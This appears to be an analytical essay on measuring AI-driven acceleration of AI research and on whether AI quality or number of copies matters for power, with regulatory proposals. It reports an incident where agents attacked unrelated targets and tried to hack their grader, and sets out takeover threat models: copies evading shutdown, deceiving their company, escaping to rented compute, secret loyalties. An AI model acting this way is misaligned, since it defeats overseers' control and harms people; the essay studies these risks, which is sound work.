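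Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides a broader measure. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, then grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how the company does each kind of work, and a separate Claude rated AI's role on Epoch AI's scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

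In August, Claude "led" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means roughly that AI does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of it.

The index combines judgment with the ability to carry out instructions, so it isn't a pure measure of quality. It may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude's role changed. A category counts only when Claude's role reaches the "leads" level, so a gradual improvement can bring many categories to that level within a few months. Because Claude provides the ratings, a new version of Claude could also change the index by rating the same work differently.

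### Whether Anthropic's models are improving faster

Anthropic has a formal reason to measure how fast its models improve. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as improvement at least twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra (2026) explains this definition in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

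In August, Anthropic was just below a twofold research speedup by its own account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version of the company's risk report, in which Anthropic found that AI was making research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models could already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

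The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
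|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not be surprising) |

Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the table measures how fast best-system quality is rising. A factor of 2 means that Anthropic's models gained points twice as fast as before, not that the models became twice as good.

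The result depends partly on models Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project calculate that this corresponds to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They had not expected so much acceleration so soon, and they all moved their forecasts for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to 2027.

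METR's judgment also relies on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying the information could help other companies speed up their AI development.

### How the figures fit together

Anthropic could produce eight times as much code and still improve its models only about twice as fast. Kwa calculates that the extra code makes researchers roughly 2.8 times as productive. They still need computing power for experiments, so overall progress speeds up by less than their productivity does. Kwa uses an estimate from Greenblatt in which the overall speedup is the researchers' productivity multiplier raised to the power 0.55, which gives 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

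Researchers disagree about that last step. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Its employees had reported a fourfold gain, so they would need to become about 40 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that becoming about 5 times as productive would be enough, and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8 times. The table shows how much progress would speed up under each view if that view's exponent stayed constant and computing power didn't change.

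| Source of the conversion | Uplift needed to double progress | Pace if uplift is 2.8 | Pace if uplift is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's exponent, as used by Kwa | 3.5 | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.6x | 1.8x |
| AI Futures Project, as read by Redwood Research | 8 | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 | 1.2x | 1.3x |

METR's guess of a 1.7-fold speedup from AI is hard to reconcile with the last row unless AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 17 times as productive by October. The other rows seem possible. The 1.8 in the first row is close to 1.7, but this is weak evidence for that row's conversion, because both numbers are very uncertain and Kwa's covers an earlier period.

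Claude's better research decisions may have contributed relatively little so far, because people still make most of the important ones. In Tadepalli's model, research capacity could rise only about 2.2-fold even if Claude did all of the 26 percent of work that it leads, in unlimited amounts. Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, so its total contribution could be larger.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the recent data show that better models add much more labor than expected. The roughly twofold speedup in AI research, achieved mainly with more labor, also rules out the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labor almost useless. But compute could still become a bottleneck somewhat later, so Davidson moved only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion.

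### Other explanations for the faster pace

More computing power is an alternative explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. But compute for experiments is a separate input, and at OpenAI the number of experiments and the available compute rose together.

A better training method could also have made progress easier. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90 percent faster around April 2024, roughly when companies started to develop reasoning models. AI agents could do very little research then, so the pace of progress can almost double without much help from them. That speedup can't explain a further doubling after October 2025, because METR's comparison period begins in March 2024 and already includes nearly all of it. Another advance in training could explain it, and METR thinks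 factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of models and tests. If the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, it would overstate how fast later ones improved. METR suggests this as one possible reason that the figure is 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks also consist mostly of well-specified tasks, and the newest models score close to the maximum on many of them.

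Surveys of employees are weaker evidence. *When AI builds itself* reports a March survey of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

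People can misjudge even whether AI helps them. In early 2025, METR (2026) found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. In a later experiment, developers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less. Both of these later results are statistically compatible with no effect. They may also greatly underestimate the speedup, because developers increasingly avoided the experiment, or kept tasks out of it, when they expected AI to help a lot.

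Counting discoveries requires neither surveys nor benchmarks. In an August 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush look for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Algorithms are the closest of these to AI research, but companies keep many of their best training methods secret, and a simple count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer.

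Every measure of output is also delayed. METR (2026) notes that an acceleration in capabilities becomes visible only after a model has the new capabilities. If AI sped up Anthropic's research in October, part of the effect may not appear in benchmark scores until 2027.

### The most useful missing measurement

The most useful figure for separating the effects of more AI labor from those of better AI judgment would probably be a company's algorithmic progress per unit of experimental compute. The company could estimate progress from how much less computation it needs each quarter to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Buying more chips wouldn't directly raise this figure. More copies of the same AI would raise it somewhat by catching mistakes before experiments run, but better judgment about which experiments to run could raise it a great deal.

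A company could also record whether a person or an AI proposed each experiment, and how often the results improved the next model. The comparison would be fairest if the company set aside some compute and assigned it at random to human and AI proposals. Otherwise, researchers might leave the easy experiments to AI, which would make its choices look better than they are.

Two figures would be much easier to collect. The first is how researchers divide their time. If Anthropic's researchers now spend 17 percent of their time coding, Kwa's table implies that AI has made each hour of coding 23 times as productive and that other work has become the bottleneck. If they spend 83 percent, the implied gain per hour is less than fivefold. The second is how research spending is divided between staff and computing, including the cost of running agents. A rising share for agents would suggest that the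 company is replacing human labor with AI labor, though cheaper chips or higher salaries would also change the share.

Anthropic has proposed that frontier companies report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee AI agents and how they allocate compute. Its oversight figures show how little of the agents' work people can now check. According to IT之家, an automated system blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent actions in August. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and human reviewers look at the 50 or so with the highest priority.

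## Which quantity matters for power

AI could change who holds power if AI systems together overpower humanity, if a small group uses AI to dominate everyone else, or if one developer gets so far ahead that its competitors never catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control it as separate problems. An AI that always obeyed its owner would never seize power for itself, but it would be very well suited to helping an owner seize power.

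### Overpowering humanity by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. "Defeat" here means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The argument goes as follows:

1. A company trains an AI that can do anything a person can do by working remotely from a computer.
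2. The company uses the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year.
3. The copies earn money to pay for more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so their population could reach billions.
4. Some copies get servers that people can't shut down, perhaps by recruiting human allies to rent them or by deceiving the company that runs them.
5. From there, they build weapons or take control of existing ones until they can overpower everyone else.

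Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That many workers would be about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

The compute assumed for running human-level AI still looks reasonable. GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks comes to between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second of human work. Training compute matters more. If human-level AI needs only 10²⁷ operations to train, the same division gives 300,000 copies instead of 300 million. A company can also run copies on chips that weren't used for training, but if human-level AI arrives early, the initial population would probably be much smaller.

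The argument also depends on the copies acting together. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves why the AIs would do this to other essays. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs are all on the same side, because the outcome then depends on the total numbers and resources of AIs and people. The reply is correct given that condition, but the main dispute is whether AIs from competing companies would ever be on the same side.

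The similarity between copies of a single model makes them bad at producing varied ideas, but it could make them good at conspiring. They come from the same training, so if one has a harmful goal, the others probably have it too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal. The incident shows that copies working on the same job can cooperate in ways nobody asked for, but it is weak evidence that AIs from different companies could keep up a secret plan for months.

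Amodei worries that a swarm of AIs that is more capable but no better behaved could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His worry concerns the quality of the AIs as well as their number.

People could also switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expects this to be hard once AI runs much of the economy. He thinks keeping AI scarce would also be dangerous, because if only a few copies existed, an escaped copy could rent or hack plenty of unused computing power. Epoch AI's figures suggest that around 10 million H100 equivalents were outside the five largest AI developers at the end of 2025. At the median rate that Denain and colleagues estimated for OpenAI, 1 percent of those chips could run about 1.5 million human-equivalent workers. Renting that 1 percent at $2 per chip-hour would cost $1.8 billion a year, so an escaped AI would have to become very rich or steal a lot of computing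 power without anyone noticing.

Large numbers also make secrets harder to keep. If 300 million copies each had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, about 300 would reveal it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

I think the argument shows that superhuman quality isn't necessary for a takeover. It is much less clear how far below human level the copies could be and still succeed. If they can't do one essential step, such as deceiving security staff for months, running a thousand times as many copies may only produce more failed attempts.

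### Minds that find better options

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects quality to matter more than numbers. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) cites the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence. The two lineages separated roughly six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, with a similar basic design. Yet people have built nuclear reactors and gone to the Moon, and no number of chimpanzees could do either. If such a modest change in brains made so much difference, a modest improvement on the human brain might also make a large difference.

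Yudkowsky also argues that adding scientists has brought surprisingly little extra progress, and that science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra people. This implies a λ well below 1.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies the argument to a conflict between people and a superintelligence. A weak chess player can predict that a top chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. Real conflict is harder for the weaker side than chess because nobody knows all the rules. A better mind could exploit facts about biology, computers or human psychology that its opponents haven't discovered. A large group can prepare only for attacks that at least one of its members can imagine, so adding people of the same ability may not help.

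How much best-system quality matters for power depends on how much there is to gain from being smarter than people. A superintelligence has no advantage over a careful child at tic-tac-toe, because both can play perfectly. Chess can be played far better than humans play it. The same is probably true of war and politics, but they also involve luck, secret information and physical work that takes time. Even a brilliant plan to design a new weapon might require months of experiments.

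Another reply is that humans became powerful mainly through culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people survive by learning techniques that earlier generations developed, rather than by working them out for themselves. European explorers starved in parts of Australia where the local people had lived well for thousands of years. In an experiment by Herrmann and colleagues (2007), two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from others.

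In Henrich's account, the size and connectedness of a population affect how much it knows. The Polar Inuit of Greenland lost the skills to make kayaks and bows after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their most knowledgeable members. This happened because too few experts were left to preserve the knowledge, not because people's brains had changed. They relearned the skills about forty years later from Inuit who arrived from Baffin Island.

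If Henrich is right, the comparison with chimpanzees is partly evidence that the number of minds matters for power. A large population of AI copies that shared everything it learned could build up its own culture very quickly. Henrich's view also suggests that a slightly better AI wouldn't repeat the jump from chimpanzees to humans, because today's models have already learned from most of what people have written.

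The reply doesn't fully defeat Yudkowsky's argument. Chimpanzees never developed reactors or spacecraft, however many there were, because they can't learn from one another well enough. Human brains had to become good enough at this before large numbers could help. Nobody knows whether there is another such threshold above the human level. If there is, crossing it would matter far more than having more copies of a system below it.

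### Whether one developer could outrun the rest

The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in a 2008 blog exchange that later became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson thinks a modern economy's power comes from many specialized tools and pieces of knowledge held by many different firms. Most innovations are small, and they spread as firms sell products, copy competitors and hire one another's staff. A company that improves its own tools therefore makes the whole economy a little richer and rarely gets far ahead. A single AI would outgrow everyone else only if it improved itself faster than the rest of the world could improve all its AIs together.

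One of Hanson's examples is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart's laboratory built computer tools partly to help its staff build better tools, which resembles how an AI would improve itself. The tools were extremely influential, but other people developed them further, and the laboratory never became especially powerful.

On Hanson's view, a developer's share of the world's total AI labor matters more than whether it has the best model. The table shows how much computing power the largest developers used in December 2025, according to Epoch AI. The percentages assume that about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide.

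| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |
| Everyone else | about 9.9 million | 62% |

The estimates for individual companies and for the world total are uncertain. Google DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI. If installing new chips takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million were in operation, and the five companies used about half of them.

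No developer had close to a majority of the computing power. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, which is a lead of only about six months if the number of copies of fixed quality grows eightfold a year. Running 2.8 times as many copies of the same model would produce 1.7 times as much research if λ = 0.5.

The companies that use the most chips don't necessarily own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and Google rents some of it to its competitor Anthropic. A cloud company could drastically reduce a developer's total cognitive labor by ending their contract, without affecting the quality of the developer's best model.

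Hanson's argument is weaker if AI speeds up research a great deal. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its closest competitor, and both improve by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap is 7 points. If the leader then automates its research and improves ten times as fast, it will gain 70 points in the six months before its competitor can do the same. In general,

capability gap = lead time × leader's rate of progress

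At the roughly twofold pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead would be worth 14 points. A tenfold pace would require much more acceleration than anyone has measured. In Tadepalli's model, that pace would also have to continue despite the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the shortage of human labor for tasks AI can't do. Even so, Hanson's historical examples may be a poor guide to this case, because none of those firms could multiply its research staff by copying software.

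More total labor could also help a developer that starts with a worse model. Bostrom's claim about indirect reach implies that a large enough collective could eventually build a better mind, but a competitor would have to do so before the leader does.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways leaders of governments or AI companies could use AI to take control of a country. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to one person. Somebody could also train an AI to have a secret loyalty that remains when other organizations use it.

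The power a group gains from exclusive access to AI depends mostly on best-system quality. A small group with AI that can defeat a country's computer security might need very little AI labor. Its advantage comes from the gap in quality between its AI and its opponents' AI, so even an extremely capable model gives no special advantage if everybody has it.

A ruler's ability to replace people with AI depends mostly on total AI cognitive labor. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and sometimes those people refuse. In October 1989, the East German security forces in Leipzig did not fire on a huge crowd of protesters, and the government fell within weeks. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees for 16 million people. At the same ratio, a country with the population of the United States would need about 1.9 million. A ruler who could use AI to do the reading,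 listening and paperwork of such a force would need far fewer people to cooperate.

That work doesn't require a frontier model. A model that needs less compute may be good enough to read private messages, and Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run at least 11 times as many copies of it. But AI would need robots or drones to replace soldiers on the street. A government that automated its surveillance but not its army could still face a mutiny.

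Both quantities matter for secret loyalties. The model has to be good enough that important institutions want to use it and skilled enough to hide its loyalty. Every copy then has the same loyalty, so conspirators who once had to recruit thousands of officials separately would only have to tamper with one training run.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies test their models for hidden loyalties, forbid them to help with coups, and share powerful capabilities with several organizations that can check one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to frontier AI. Wider access makes a coup harder, but it also gives criminals more opportunities to misuse the models.

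### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this tradeoff in April 2026. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws, and had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public, but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

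Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates how large the jump in ability was. It separates finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack, called an *exploit*, and combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly test exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Many early comparisons found the two models about equal, partly because they used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

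The improvement in finding flaws is harder to measure. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, which would pay for 800 billion output tokens at $125 per million. If the model needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, that would be equivalent to 100,000 to 1 million days of human work, though the real number would be lower because input tokens would use some of the budget. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

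In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues for quantity. Fort's security company, AISLE, gave eight small, cheap models code containing some of the best-known flaws that Mythos Preview had found. All eight recognized one of the flaws, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. Fort concludes that many adequate searchers who look everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant searcher who has to guess where to look.

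Critics pointed out that AISLE had already done much of the work for the small models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the models received detailed context, including which parts of the code to examine. In a comment on the post's LessWrong version, Fort answered that this was only a toy experiment and that AISLE's full system had found previously unknown flaws in heavily tested software. The full system's results are better evidence for Fort's view, but they come from an expert-built system that uses a range of models, not from large numbers of weak ones.

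The small models also raised many false alarms. AISLE showed six of them a corrected version of the code three times each. Only one model correctly reported no flaw all three times, and three reported a flaw every time. A search using thousands of copies of such models could overwhelm programmers with false reports.

A model that is better at writing exploits can more reliably confirm suspected flaws, because a flaw is real if the model can turn it into a working attack in a safe test environment. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview had few false positives. This reliable check makes a large number of attempts useful.

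Quality seems to have mattered most for complete attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Capturing the network takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 3 of its 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed none of its 10 attempts and averaged 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

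At a success rate of 30 percent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 97 percent of the time. Opus 4.6's ten failures are statistically compatible with any success rate up to about 26 percent, so the test can't show whether many copies of it could have done the same job. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a real security team, repeated failures could get an attacker caught.

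The exclusive advantage probably didn't last long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in most of 2025. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026, though AISI warns that its results don't predict whether they will match such a large recent jump. SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

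A few months may be enough to fix many important flaws, but would also give an owner with bad intentions enough time to attack. Anthropic alone chose which organizations got access, and most of the launch partners were large American companies. In October, Anthropic opened the program to other security professionals through three levels of access.

A steady rise in quality can also cause a sudden change in power. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend given its larger size, but that it crossed a threshold at which its hacking skills became frightening. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber ability fell from eight months to 4.7 months between November 2025 and February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster rate.

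### Rules for the best system

In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, independent experts would test each model for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that was too dangerous. Several state laws already require companies to describe their safety practices, but Amodei argues that transparency is no longer enough.

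Testing is the most direct way to detect a jump like Mythos Preview's, but it works less well for dangers that come from large numbers of copies. An inspector might correctly find that one copy of a model can't run a country's surveillance system, even though a government with a hundred million copies could run it. The result also depends on how much computation the inspector uses. In AISI's network test, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens could get further than the model did in the test.

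A rule that applies only before release has another gap, because a company can use a model internally first. Internal use could accelerate AI research or help a small group take power, and the public might not know that the model exists.

Other rules use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is convenient because a company can estimate it before training begins. But MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year, so a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as the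 ones it was meant to cover. Training compute also does not measure how many copies of a model a company will run.

### Rules for total capacity

Governments can count chips instead. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report computing clusters that could do more than 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at low precision. A US export rule from January 2025 would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, but the US government withdrew it before companies had to comply.

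Chip counts measure how much AI labor a country or company could have, including for work that needs only a mediocre model. They become outdated as software improves. If the efficiency of running models rises 3.22-fold a year, 50,000 chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same quality after two years. A chip count also doesn't change when somebody steals or trains a much better model. A regulator would have to count chip users as well as owners, since OpenAI and Anthropic would barely appear on a list of owners.

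Yudkowsky and Soares favor a strict chip limit, even though their main concern is quality. They suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, and developers need them to train better models. So limiting capacity can also slow the growth of quality, but only if the limit is strict enough to prevent that training.

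A narrower option would be to limit how much AI labor a company can use for AI research. Suppose a law allowed three agent-workdays for each human workday, just below the 3.1 that OpenAI reported in August. If the limit counted running time, a company could switch to faster copies, which in Dean's example write 30 times as many tokens per hour. If it counted tokens, the company could use a larger model that achieves more per token. A limit on labor also does little to slow progress that comes from better research taste.

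### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's latest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), combines the two approaches. The law it proposes for frontier AI has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limits would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30.

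The effect of a wait depends on how fast research is moving. Suppose the previous model is half as useful for research as the new one, and the company keeps using it during the wait. The table shows how long the company would then take to build its next model.

| Time without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 127 days | 150 days | 165 days |
| 30 days | 37 days | 60 days | 60 days |

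A 60-day wait adds 25 percent when building a model takes four months and 100 percent when it takes one. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI research has become very fast, which is when governments are likely to need the time. In the bottom right case, the company can't use its new model until after it has built the next one with the old model's help.

The wait delays the use of better models but doesn't limit the number of copies of existing ones. If the number of copies grows eightfold a year, a company would have about 40 percent more of them after 60 days and 67 percent more after 90. With λ = 0.5, those increases would raise its research effort by 19 and 29 percent. The rule as described also covers only AI research, so a company or government could still use the new model immediately for hacking or political strategy.

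If every developer waited equally long, the leader would stay ahead by about the same amount of time. But slower progress would shrink the capability gap, which is lead time multiplied by the rate of progress. A developer that ignored the rule could catch up or get ahead. This is partly why Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he thinks would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI before democracies do.

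In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company in the lead. Outsiders can't easily see which model a company's researchers are using, so without inspectors with access to internal records, they would have to take the company's word that it had waited.
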